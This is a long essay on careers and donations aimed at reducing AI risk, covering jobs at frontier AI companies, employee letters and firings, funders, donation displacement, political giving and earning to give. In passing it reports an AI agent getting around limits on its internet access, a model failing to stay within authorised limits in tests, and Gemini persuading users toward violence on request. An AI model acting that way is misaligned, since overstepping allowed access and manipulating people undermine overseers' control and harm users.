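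Few applicants to AI companies could be that sure. Anthropic grew from about 1,000 employees in November 2024 to about 5,300 when it filed to go public, according to Sukheja's *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies*. A company growing that fast isn't filling a fixed number of places, and an engineer it rejects can apply to its competitors. 80,000 Hours adds that a job offer is evidence that the applicant would do the work better than the next candidate, which is bad if the work is harmful.

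George also does good only by being less productive than his rival would be. An engineer who planned to work slowly at an AI company would have to deceive their employer and would probably lose the job. The argument works better for people whose job is to exercise judgement. Someone who decides whether a test result should delay a release can openly be stricter than the next candidate would have been. But Williams's objection applies to that job too if the person thinks the whole enterprise is wrong.

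### How much influence employees had in 2026

On 28 July, employees of several AI companies published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI research. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reported 1,134 signatories that day. Nearly a quarter of them, 267, signed anonymously, according to a copy of the list posted online in akrolsmir's *Pacing the Frontier* (2026).

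The AI blogger Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* reproduces a rough count of the letter's signatories by company. They made up 9.8% of Anthropic's staff, 3.3% of OpenAI's and 1.9% of Google DeepMind's. The 546 from Anthropic were over four times the number of people Glass.ai had counted in safety jobs there, so support for the letter extends beyond safety teams.

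These employees faced little resistance. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist signed the letter, and both companies endorsed it. It contained no request for any company to slow down. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, thought the wording was far too mild. He argued that if bridge engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, the authorities would close it at once.

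The letter gained urgency because it appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, but Anthropic had already called for such tools in June. Staff contributed at least the term "pacing", which OpenAI researcher Jasmine Wang coined, according to a later letter from her and two colleagues described in KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). By September, Amodei and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, were both endorsing the idea.

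OpenAI seems to have paused training because of incidents. In May, Todd told Qureshi that companies were unlikely to pause voluntarily. Two months later, Altman said that the Hugging Face attack had forced OpenAI to pause, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI paused training again in September after an agent got around limits on its internet access, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026).

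Staff had a clearer part in OpenAI's decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026) that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits during internal tests. The people who ran those tests influenced a release by doing their ordinary jobs, which is some evidence in favour of taking such a job. However, OpenAI was under intense public scrutiny, and the same results might have mattered less a year earlier. The effect may also have been brief, since OpenAI had released GPT-6.2 Astra by November, when Zvi reviewed the news in *AI #195*.

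### Resignations and firings

Several employees resigned in protest during 2026. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) reported departures from OpenAI and Anthropic in February. David Robinson, who led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, left in the autumn and argued that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants, according to *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026).

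Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September had a much more visible effect. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes a surge in public attention to AI risk, which grew further when chief executives called for a slowdown. But METR's report on the Hugging Face attack, published days earlier, had already shaken Coxon. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) points out that important staff still at Anthropic publicly endorsed his warning, which hadn't happened after previous resignations. An alarming incident, an outside investigation and support from colleagues all helped his message spread. Someone who takes a job intending to resign in protest can't count on any of these, and will be helping the company until they leave.

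Employees who stay and speak up also take risks. Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Wang and two other safety researchers, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said the three had repeatedly broken rules on sensitive information and denied punishing them for raising concerns. The researchers called the stated reasons pretexts, denied sharing company secrets and said they never received a written explanation.

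According to the Hindustan Times reprint, OpenAI was investigating a leak about its model designs, and its investigators asked to see the researchers' private messages to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Greenblatt denies leaking anything to reporters. Outsiders don't have enough evidence to tell which account is right. Korbak had been OpenAI's technical contact for METR's investigation. Zvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* quotes an earlier public post in which Korbak said he was glad to be free to criticise the company. He now says former colleagues are afraid to raise safety concerns or talk to outside groups. If he is right, the firings have reduced the influence of the remaining safety staff, whatever OpenAI's reasons were.

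### The case for joining and the case against

80,000 Hours sums up its recommendation as "it's complicated". It thinks a job at a frontier AI company is the best option for some readers, but that some of these jobs could be extremely harmful. In 2024 some people in effective altruism urged it to stop advertising OpenAI jobs altogether, but it kept listing security and direct safety roles there. It also discloses that Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of its largest funder, is married to Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei.

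80,000 Hours' newer page, *What should you do next?*, is more enthusiastic about people already at these companies. It says they have rare influence that may soon disappear, and gives three examples from OpenAI. In one, current employees' complaints about the company's political activities led it to make commitments. The other two are people who left: Jade Leung, now chief technology officer of the UK's AI Security Institute, and Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the AI 2027 scenario. These two cases show how useful experience at OpenAI can be later, but provide little evidence about influence from inside.

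Wiblin, who hosts 80,000 Hours' podcast, wants staff to object loudly and sometimes to quit. He thinks companies listen partly because they fear losing talented people. Dario Amodei tries to use the same fear to improve his competitors. According to Sukheja, he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and says that after a few such messages rivals almost always become more interested in the practice. This may well work for practices that are easy to adopt, but a rival is much less likely to copy one that would make it fall behind. Amodei also has an obvious interest in presenting Anthropic as a good influence.

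Zarkesh thinks Anthropic's distrust of its competitors has alienated the people it hoped to influence, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 离职研究员：阿莫迪和奥尔特曼不妨坐下来好好谈谈*. On 2 December, while Zarkesh's letter was attracting press coverage, Amodei announced measures to slow the development of Anthropic's next model. The letter is unlikely to have caused them, because such measures take time to plan.

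Coxon goes further and objects to for-profit companies building this technology at all. According to The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026), he said two months after resigning that there was no longer enough time for safety research to solve the problem, and that only political action would slow the companies down. If he is right, a safety researcher might do more good as a legislative aide.

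Staff who defend their jobs often make a more modest claim than Amodei. They say their own research is useful and they can get particular safety measures adopted, whatever they think of the company. The events of 2026 fit this claim better than the hope of changing a company's direction. Even a reckless company may adopt a safety measure that takes few resources if someone inside has it ready, but it took a serious incident to make OpenAI stop training.

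### What to check before accepting

Managers and future colleagues are a biased source, since the company selects people who believe in it. Recent leavers can give another view. A candidate could ask both groups:

- When did this team last delay or change a release, and who could have overruled it?
- How much computing power does the team have, and has it received what the company promised?
- Can managers move its members to capabilities work? 80,000 Hours has heard of companies suggesting other roles to people who applied for safety jobs.
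- Who approves publications, and which results has the team been unable to publish in the past year?
- Which outside researchers may staff talk to, about what, and through which channels? Korbak wants companies to set clear rules on this.

Candidates should get the answers about outside contacts and the terms for leaving in writing. Until May 2024, OpenAI used financial incentives to get departing staff to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or revealing that the agreements existed. Candidates should ask for the exit agreement and the share plan before accepting, and have an employment lawyer check whether they could lose shares they have already earned if they speak out. Owning shares may also make it harder to work later for a government or an independent evaluator.

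Employees can leave more easily if they have savings and friends whose income doesn't depend on the company. Before joining, candidates can also list what would make them resign and give the list to someone outside the company who will remind them of it. The list might include a transfer to capabilities work, a ban on publishing serious safety findings, or the release of a model that failed the company's own tests.

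## What a donation adds and where to give it

People who prefer not to work on these risks themselves can fund others who do. The effect of their donations depends heavily on larger funders, because many of the organisations they might support already get most of their income from one foundation.

### Who pays for the work now

Philanthropic spending on AI safety is growing quickly. The funder Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone and expected to pass $1 billion for the year. Most of its money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna.

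*AI safety funder bulletin* (2026) compares the main funders, but many of its figures are guesses. For example, its figure for Longview Philanthropy, which advises large donors, comes from doubling the amount added to the group's website in the first half of the year.

| Funder | AI safety giving in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million (its own figure is $351 million) | $1 billion |
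| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Lightcone Commons | None (new in 2026) | $20 million |
| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | $20 million |
| Manifund | $6 million | $6 million |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $3 million | No estimate |

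With two smaller funders included, the bulletin's figures add up to about $550 million for 2025 and $1.8 billion for 2026, though they include some money twice. Coefficient's share falls from over 70% to about 56%. Its influence is larger than its share because it also advises other donors. In 2025 it directed more than $200 million, across all its causes, from donors other than Good Ventures. Two funders that look independent may therefore be following the same advice.

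The Survival and Flourishing Fund is small by comparison but has different priorities. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, funds it. Besides research, he wants to support ways of restricting AI, such as liability laws, speed limits and off-switches.

The OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI, could become one of the largest funders. WTOP News' *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1B in grants* (2026) reports that the foundation promised $25 billion in October 2025 without saying when it would spend the money. In March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the following year, compared with the $7.6 million it granted in 2024.

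Much of the OpenAI Foundation's money will do little to reduce existential risk. It is giving more than $125 million for health datasets (Mahajan and Trefethen, *Public Data for Health*, 2026) and $50 million to 163 community nonprofits (OpenAI Foundation, *Supporting Communities*, 2026). Its "AI resilience" programme is more relevant. OpenAI says it will support biosecurity and independent tests of AI models, as well as work on children's safety. But anyone who uses this money to test OpenAI's models will depend on a funder that owns a large stake in the company.

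### The money from Anthropic's stock-market listing

In November 2026 Anthropic sold shares to the public at $83 each, which valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, according to Mint's *Anthropic's $81 billion IPO creates a massive payday*. An Associated Press report published by KSL says Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the offer price.

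Many Anthropic employees plan to give too. About half of them are in a scheme where the company matches the shares they pledge to charity, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic commits 5 percent of its stock* (2026). Anthropic is also committing 5% of its shares, worth about $75 billion at the listing valuation, to a new Anthropic Public Benefit Fund.

Charities can't budget on these figures, because the money is only pledged. The founders can decide when to give, and their shares may fall before they do. Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". Most employees also have to wait. They could sell 10% of their shares on the first day and can sell another 35% after the first quarterly results. After that they must schedule sales in advance, often at least 60 days ahead. Many can't sell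 or donate most of their shares until spring 2027.

The Public Benefit Fund will stay under Anthropic's ownership. RTTNews' *Anthropic Commits 5% Stake To New Public Benefit Fund* (2026) reports that the plan needed shareholder approval and that Anthropic has ruled out using the fund's shares for lobbying or political donations. The purposes the company has mentioned include helping workers affected by AI.

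Many other causes hope to benefit. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has spent months preparing to grow, and a charity for wild animals expects "quite a bit" of new support for animal advocacy. The US Treasury Secretary has said that at least one Anthropic co-founder will donate to a savings programme for American children.

The effect on funding for existential risk reduction is uncertain. If the founders gave away 5% of the $112 billion each year and a quarter of that went to existential risk, the field would gain $1.4 billion a year. If instead the share price halved, they gave away 2% a year, and a tenth of that went to existential risk, the field would gain $112 million a year.

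The source of the money may also affect who receives it. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* predicts that much of the employees' money will pass through Coefficient, Longview and a few similar advisers, and that little will reach critics of the industry such as PauseAI. It quotes Anthropic's Holden Karnofsky as saying that employees could become a major source of donations for nonprofits that might review the company's safety. An auditor of Anthropic has a conflict of interest if its donors hold Anthropic shares. Donors with no stake in an AI company can help by funding auditors and critics who need to be independent. Transformer has its own interest here, since Coefficient is its main funder.

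### What happens to a $10,000 gift

Funder displacement occurs when a donation leads another funder to give less to the same recipient. Suppose a charity gets most of its budget from one foundation and a new donor gives it $10,000. If the foundation has already fixed its grant, the charity has $10,000 more to spend. If the foundation cuts its grant by 70 cents for every outside dollar, the charity gains $3,000. If the foundation tops the charity up to an agreed budget, the charity gains almost nothing.

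The foundation can spend whatever it saves on its next-best grant. The table shows the gift's value if that grant does 80% as much good per dollar as the charity, and its value if the donor thinks the grant does no good.

| The foundation's reaction | Extra money for the charity | Money freed | Value if the next-best grant is 80% as good | Value if the next-best grant does no good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
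| Keeps its grant unchanged | $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| Cuts its grant by $7,000 | $3,000 | $7,000 | $8,600 | $3,000 |
| Cuts its grant by $10,000 | $0 | $10,000 | $8,000 | $0 |

In general, the gift is worth G × [(1 − d) + d × v], where G is its size, d is the share that displaces foundation funding, and v is the value of the foundation's next-best grant relative to the charity. Displacement matters little to a donor who broadly agrees with the foundation, but a donor who supports a charity because the foundation's other grants seem useless or harmful may achieve nothing. v is lower still if the foundation has too few grantmakers and the freed money sits unspent.

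Some gifts attract other funding instead of displacing it. In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund matched donations to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) up to $1.3 million, as Dickens notes. It also matched up to $900,000 for Palisade Research, which demonstrates dangerous AI capabilities to policymakers. A matched gift of $10,000 brings the charity $20,000, so d is −1. But if the matching $10,000 would otherwise have gone to a project 80% as good, the gift is worth $12,000. If the fund would have given the charity the full amount anyway, the match adds nothing.

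Donors can ask a charity whether its main funder has already decided on its next grant, and whether that funder takes the charity's other income into account. They can also ask what the charity would do with another $10,000. The answers are worth checking against what happened the last time the charity raised more than it expected.

### Why approved organisations still have funding gaps

Room for more funding is the amount an organisation could use before its value per dollar falls below a funder's standard. A charity can have room for more funding even if it already has a large and enthusiastic funder. In the discussion of Coefficient Giving's May 2026 recruiting post, Luke Muehlhauser explained why organisations his team likes can be short of money.

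Some organisations want to rely less on Coefficient, and money from other funders is scarcer. A think tank or an auditor may be more credible if no single funder could close it by withdrawing its money. For these organisations, $10,000 from an independent donor can be worth more than $10,000 from Coefficient. Forethought's *2025 Fundraiser* (2025) says that Longview and Coefficient had endorsed the group and were recommending it to donors, but it was still asking the public for donations.

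Other organisations could do some good with more money, but not enough to meet Coefficient's standard. That is a reason for donors who share Coefficient's values and trust its judgement to give elsewhere, but donors who disagree with it about what matters may find these organisations worth funding.

Coefficient also can't investigate every grantee's new plans every few months, and some renewals wait in a queue. An outside gift can let a charity in that queue hire now instead of next year, although Coefficient may reduce its later grant in response. These delays may be getting shorter. Coefficient says a typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the investigator. Twelve days after a first conversation, it approved $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety.

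Sometimes a charity seems underfunded only because the donor's information is old. Muehlhauser suggested that some charities people describe as underfunded may have just received a huge grant. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. A donor who relied on last year's recommendations could easily have missed both grants.

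Coefficient has estimated that the AI safety projects it recommends to outside donors are typically two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal spending on AI safety, because Coefficient is less well placed to fund those projects itself. This suggests that small donations can still be unusually cost-effective, but the estimate predates most of this year's growth, and Coefficient has an interest in attracting other donors.

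### Funds, charities, regranting and lotteries

The main ways to give differ in how much work they require, who chooses the recipient, and how easily a donor can check past results.

| Way to give | Cost to the donor | Who chooses | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed fund | Very little time | The fund's grantmakers | Often a list of grants with reasons |
| Single charity | Hours or days of research | The donor | The charity's own reports |
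| Regranting | Some time to choose a regrantor or project | A regrantor or the donor | Often complete, but for many small projects |
| Donor lottery | Little time, except for the winner | The winner | Mostly reports by individual winners |
| 501(c)(4) group | Research, and no tax deduction | The donor | Patchy, since much lobbying is private |
| Candidate | Research, no deduction and a legal limit | The donor, then the campaign | Bills and votes |

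Managed funds suit people who don't want to compare charities themselves. Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each, and its grantmakers made six grants. Longview publishes an annual report on this fund. It also runs private funds for people giving over $100,000, but reports on those only to their donors. This lets the private funds support confidential projects but prevents outsiders from checking the results.

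Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026* (2026) describes five grants from a small fund, totaling a little over $1 million, and gives a reason for each. The largest, $500,000, went to FAR.AI for tests of whether AI models manipulate people. FAR.AI had already found that Google's Gemini would, when asked, try to persuade users to endorse mass violence. Google then cut how often the model complied with such requests by more than 50 percentage points. This is good evidence of FAR.AI's ability, but it happened before the grant, so it can't show what the fund's money achieved.

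The Long-Term Future Fund makes grants of $5,000 to $200,000 to individuals and new projects. According to the bulletin, the fund was in transition in 2026 and had not published a payout report for a long time. It would be sensible for donors to ask first who now makes its decisions.

In regranting, a platform gives individuals a budget to distribute as they see fit. Manifund made 234 grants in 2025 for about $6 million, an average of roughly $26,000. The platform makes everything public and can send money within days. Regrantors can support people whom a large funder would never have time to investigate, but one person with poor judgement may be able to fund a bad project alone.

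A donor lottery gives a small donor a reason to do serious research. Suppose 50 people put in $5,000 each and draw one winner, who decides where the whole $250,000 goes. Each has a 2% chance of winning, so each still directs $5,000 on average, whatever the others would do with the money. Suppose also that 40 hours of research would find a charity that does 10% more good per dollar. That improvement is worth $500 on a $5,000 gift, or $12.50 per hour of research, but $25,000 on the whole pot, or $625 per hour. Only the winner needs to do this research, so the other 49 people can spend their time on something else.

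Giving to a single charity makes most sense for a donor who knows the field or disagrees with the grantmakers. Dickens, an extreme case, looked for a grantmaker to defer to, found none he trusted enough, and reviewed the organisations himself. He prefers groups that openly prioritise preventing extinction from AI, because he thinks others have drifted into irrelevant or harmful work. He also credits MIRI for having been among his favourites for ten years. That is some evidence that he won't regret giving to MIRI, but much weaker evidence that the gift will reduce the risk.

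US tax rules favour research and education over lobbying. A donor who saves 32 cents in tax on every deductible dollar can give a 501(c)(3) charity $1,471 at a final cost of $1,000. The same $1,000 gives a 501(c)(4) group only $1,000, so the group has to do about 47% more good per dollar to be the better choice. This difference doesn't affect people who get no deduction. Money already in a donor-advised fund, an account for charitable gifts, can't go to political groups.

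### Giving to candidates

US law limits how much one person can give to a federal candidate's own campaign, so a few large donors can't replace many smaller ones. For federal elections in 2025 and 2026, one person could give a candidate up to $3,500 for the primary and another $3,500 for the general election. A campaign that wants to raise $1 million from individuals for a primary therefore needs at least 286 donors. One person could also give up to $5,000 a year to an ordinary political action committee (PAC), which can pass money on to candidates. Only US citizens and permanent residents may give.

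A super PAC, by contrast, can accept unlimited sums but can't give money to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. A billionaire can therefore use one to buy adverts about a candidate but not to pay the candidate's staff. Someone at Americans for Responsible Innovation, a 501(c)(4) group with its own PAC, told Dickens that this is why its PAC depends on small donors, even if the group as a whole has plenty of money.

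The value of a campaign gift depends on how much it changes the result. Suppose an extra $1 million raises a candidate's chance of winning by three percentage points. At that rate, a $3,500 gift raises that chance by about 1 in 9,500. The gift is worthwhile only if having this person in Congress does more good than $33 million spent on the donor's next-best option. That may be plausible for someone who would write and negotiate AI laws, but hardly for someone in a safe seat who would only vote for them reliably.

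Groups on both sides of the debate over AI regulation raised large sums for the 2026 elections. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026) reports that Leading the Future, which wants light regulation, had received $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Public First Action, which wants more oversight, had raised $80 million, half of it from Anthropic.

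| | Public First | Leading the Future |
|---|---|---|
| Position on AI | Stricter regulation | Light federal regulation |
| Spending on the elections | Over $63 million | At least $54 million |
| Candidates elected to Congress | 10 of 17 | 41 of 48 |
| Spending on Alex Bores's primary | $15 million for him | $8 million against him |

These results come from NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* (2026), published when two of Leading the Future's races were still undecided. The win rates are weak evidence of what the money achieved, since Leading the Future backed many candidates in safe seats. Bores's defeat is more informative, because Public First spent nearly twice as much supporting him as Leading the Future spent opposing him.

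Public First also helped Scott Wiener, who wrote California's AI safety law, and Manny Rutinel, who wrote Colorado's, win seats in the House. It sent $3 million to a committee supporting Wiener (UA.News, *AI-linked committees spent $4.8m backing losing Graham*, 2026). Nobody can tell whether either man would have lost without the help. Democrats did very well that year, and *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning* (Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler, 2026) describes several who campaigned against data centres or the technology industry. Public First also backed several Republicans who lost.

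Spending on a candidate also doesn't guarantee that they will support the funders' positions. Leading the Future spent over $2 million on adverts for Byron Donalds, now Florida's governor-elect, who then supported state AI regulations that its funders oppose. Brockman withdrew a planned $25 million gift to the group after many OpenAI employees objected. *The Intercept* found that the two networks spent $50.7 million on primaries but put only 5% of their direct spending into contested general elections, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (2026).

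Small donors will probably also achieve more in primaries, where fewer people vote and the candidates are less well known. In a district that always elects the same party, that party's primary in effect chooses the representative. Small gifts make a much bigger difference to a campaign than to a super PAC, where $3,500 is less than 0.005% of $80 million. But opponents of regulation have an advantage after the election, because a bill must pass both houses of Congress and avoid a veto. A few friendly legislators may be enough to block a law that needs hundreds of votes to pass.

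### Biosecurity and nuclear risk

Biosecurity funding is also growing quickly, from a smaller base. Coefficient gave $30 million in 2024, $65 million in 2025 and more than $150 million in roughly the first nine months of 2026. The OpenAI Foundation also plans to fund detection and prevention. Governments still spend far more than foundations, so a donor may do the most good by paying for the first trials of something a health department could later buy in bulk, such as a cheaper mask or a method of screening wastewater. Founders Pledge's grants also went to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience in London and Future Matters in Berlin, which both work on AI and biosecurity policy.

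The MacArthur Foundation, a large funder of work on nuclear risk, decided in 2021 to leave the field. When a funder that size leaves, it opens gaps that a small donor can fill without displacing other donors. It also pushes experienced people into other work, and new money can't bring them back immediately.

Longview is trying to rebuild support for work on nuclear risk. It has four grantmakers in this area, helped launch a $10 million Nuclear Consortium in 2025, and organised a summit for very wealthy donors. Its Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund is for people giving over $100,000. Smaller donors usually have to choose an organisation themselves, such as the Nuclear Threat Initiative or the Arms Control Association.

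The growth in AI safety funding should change how donors compare the three risks. 80,000 Hours' scoring method gives AI safety a clear lead over pandemic prevention only if annual spending on AI safety is below $1 billion, and foundations alone now seem to spend more than that.

The comparison with nuclear war changes even more. Suppose foundations spend $40 million a year on nuclear risk and $1.8 billion on AI safety, 45 times as much. By Toby Ord's estimates, AI poses 100 times as much existential risk as nuclear war. If the two problems are equally tractable, another dollar for AI safety then reduces existential risk only about twice as much as another dollar for nuclear risk. If the donor instead counts expected deaths among people now alive, AI's risk was only about three times as large, so another dollar for nuclear risk does about 15 times as much good.

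These ratios exclude spending by governments and AI companies, and a donor may have good reasons to think one problem is more tractable. But most AI safety advice dates from when the field had much less money. Anyone who followed that advice mainly because AI safety was neglected has reason to reconsider nuclear risk.

### Is research well funded and advocacy neglected?

Dickens believes that advocacy on AI risk is much more neglected than technical research. The claim that research is less neglected is fairly convincing. Besides the grants to Redwood and Epoch, Coefficient has approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation that researches how to make AI systems do what people intend. The Alignment Project, a research fund created by the UK's AI Security Institute, had more than £27 million by February, according to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI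 alignment research fund*. Coefficient, the field's largest funder, says that AI safety and biosecurity have more promising projects than people to work on them, and that its own main limit is staff time rather than money. Individual research groups can still need money.

Whether advocacy is short of money depends on the kind of advocacy. Election campaigns can attract very large sums, such as Public First's $63 million. Mainstream policy groups in Washington also have wealthy supporters. Coefficient recently hired Caleb Watney to lead its AI policy work there, and Longview supported US policy advocacy in 2025 because it considered it underfunded. Dickens himself doesn't expect Americans for Responsible Innovation to struggle for money, apart from its PAC.

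Groups that want to halt the development of more powerful AI are more likely to be neglected. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient of refusing to fund her group because Coefficient serves Anthropic's interests. Coefficient may instead think the group is ineffective, and outsiders can't tell which explanation is right. Either way, a gift to PauseAI US is unlikely to replace money from Coefficient, which doesn't fund the group.

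Even a donation that doesn't displace other funding may achieve nothing. Dickens reviewed studies of protests and became fairly confident that large, peaceful, nationwide protests help, but he found no good evidence on small ones like PauseAI's. He now thinks the group's letter-writing campaigns may be its most important work. In May 2025 it organised letters asking Congress not to impose a ten-year block on AI regulation.

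People who want a halt have a good reason to give directly to groups that campaign for one, or to candidates who might vote for it, because large foundations are unlikely to fund either. Those who broadly agree with Coefficient can look for a charity that needs independent income, or give to a managed fund and save themselves the research.

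## Earning to give compared with working directly

Some people choose a job for the money it lets them give away. 80,000 Hours' *Earning to give* recommends this only in jobs that are harmless or useful, and says that donors typically give 20% to 50% of their salary.

80,000 Hours' main example of earning to give is Jeff Kaufman, a software engineer in Boston. On a Google salary of $250,000, he could donate $125,000 a year, nearly enough to pay two nonprofit chief executives at $65,000 each. He and his wife gave about $2 million over 13 years. In 2022 he left Google to work on detecting new pandemics in wastewater, and the couple now expect to do most of their good through their jobs.

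### The original argument and its conditions

Much of the original case for earning to give rested on donors' freedom to choose the best charities. MacAskill cited estimates that the best health programmes in poor countries do 60 times as much good per dollar as the median programme. By 2015, 80,000 Hours considered replaceability a fairly weak argument for earning to give. It put more weight on donors' freedom to switch causes and on some people being unusually good at earning money.

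The argument for earning to give holds only if the donation pays for more or better work than the donor would do, the recipients can hire people with it, and the job does little harm. The first condition is harder to meet than it looks from salaries alone, because someone who can earn $500,000 in finance is probably more capable than the average charity worker their money would hire. The second depends on whether a cause is short of people or money, as 80,000 Hours' *Why Earning to Give is often not the best option* points out. For example, a safety group that can't find a research manager may still not find one after raising another $100,000.

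### When a job beats a donation

Working directly does more good than earning to give if

W − R > D × m

Here W is the value of a person's direct work in a year, R is the value of the next candidate's work, D is the yearly donation, and m is the good that each donated dollar does. A convenient unit of value is the good done by one dollar of a large foundation's typical grants, so m is 1 for a donation that does as much good per dollar as those grants.

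Suppose a software engineer and a strong operations manager could each either work for a safety nonprofit or stay in business and donate.

| | Engineer | Operations manager |
|---|---|---|
| Value of direct work (W) | $280,000 | $400,000 |
| Value of the next candidate's work (R) | $250,000 | $250,000 |
| Gain from working directly (W − R) | $30,000 | $150,000 |
| Possible donation (D) | $100,000 | $20,000 |
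| Value of m at which the options are equal | 0.3 | 7.5 |

If m is 1, the engineer should donate and the operations manager should take the nonprofit job. The engineer should take the nonprofit job instead if m is below 0.3, if her work there is worth over $100,000 a year more than the next candidate's, or if the job would otherwise stay empty. In that last case she would add $160,000, which is her full $280,000 less the $120,000 salary (say) that the nonprofit would have saved. The operations manager should stay in business only if his lead over the next candidate is below $20,000 or if he can find donations more than 7.5 times as good as the foundation's.

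The engineer's $100,000 is 0.01% of the budget of a foundation that gives away $1 billion a year. If she gives to the foundation's usual grantees, her money will probably do about as much good as the least promising grant the foundation makes. But $100,000 could pay for a staff member at a group that large funders avoid, such as a campaign to halt AI development or an auditor that can't accept money from people with AI shares. If m is 3 for such a group, her gift is worth $300,000, twice what the operations manager adds. Her gift could also be worth close to nothing, since large funders sometimes have good reasons to turn a group down.

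### How the balance moved

In the mid-2010s, the median answer among 80,000 Hours staff was that about 15% of altruistic graduates from good universities who were open to any career should earn to give in the long term.

Surveys soon made direct work look even better. 80,000 Hours (2018) asked leaders of effective altruism organisations to imagine that a typical recent hire had to stop working "for you or anyone" for three years. The median leader wanted $450,000 in compensation for a junior employee and $3 million for a senior one, up from $250,000 and $1 million in 2017. Even the junior figure is $150,000 a year, more than most graduates could donate.

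80,000 Hours had little confidence in these answers and advised readers not to change their views much because of them. For junior staff, the answers ranged from $60,000 at the 10th percentile to $3.2 million at the 90th. The question was also about staff the employer had already chosen and trained, so a new applicant would be worth less. Under the terms of the question, the employee couldn't work for anyone else, so the answers may have included the good the employee would have done in another job.

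In 2024 Rethink Priorities asked 25 leaders how much compensation they would need to hire their second choice instead of their first, which is much closer to W − R. The average was $88,737 for a junior job and $455,278 for a senior one. If a hire stays for three years, this is about $30,000 a year for the junior job and $150,000 for the senior one, the gains used in the example. The averages were much higher if the job would otherwise stay empty, at $272,222 and $1.45 million.

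Some leaders found these questions too difficult, and a few very high answers can raise an average. Still, the survey suggests that someone who can donate $100,000 a year should usually turn down a junior job that another good candidate would fill. It gives much less support for turning down a senior job.

Between the two surveys, nonprofits gained and lost a large new source of money. Sam Bankman-Fried had founded the cryptocurrency exchange FTX with the stated aim of earning to give, and its Future Fund promised grants to many nonprofits. While that money seemed secure, an extra $100,000 from an engineer looked much less important than another person working directly. FTX went bankrupt in 2022, and billions of dollars of its customers' money went missing. Nonprofits lost grants they had counted on, and some had to return money they had already received.

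Money was tighter for the next few years. The organisations in the 2024 survey said they could use another $86 million over the following year before extra spending became less than half as cost-effective as it was at the time. If their existing work was as good as a foundation's typical grants, m was between 0.5 and 1, and the engineer's gift was worth $50,000 to $100,000. That is well above the $30,000 she would have added in a junior job. But most of these organisations supported the effective altruism movement, so their answers are weak evidence about funding needs in AI safety or biosecurity.

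Foundations' spending on AI safety may more than triple in 2026, from about $550 million to $1.8 billion. If returns are logarithmic, each extra dollar would then do about 31% as much good as before. If m was 1 in 2025, the engineer's $100,000 would now be worth about $31,000, almost exactly what she would add by working directly. One year's growth in funding could therefore make the two options about equally good, when donating had been clearly better.

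Expected donations may again fail to arrive, as they did with FTX. Transformer points out that Anthropic, unlike FTX, has a real product with real revenue, and that charities wouldn't have to return gifts of legitimately earned shares if the price fell. But if the price fell before the gifts were made, charities would still receive less. An engineer who stayed in industry could respond by giving more, while one who had left might find it hard to return to the same salary.

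### Donating shares in AI companies

Anthropic's employees have an unusually strong reason to donate, because the company adds to their gifts. UA.News' *Anthropic's IPO could direct up to $156 billion to charity*, which summarises a TechCrunch report, reports that Anthropic gives three shares for each share donated by longer-serving staff and one for each donated by newer staff. A longer-serving employee who donates $1 million in shares therefore sends $4 million to charity, and a newer one $2 million. Anthropic's other shareholders bear most of the cost of the matching shares, so the match takes less money from other charities than a foundation's matching offer might.

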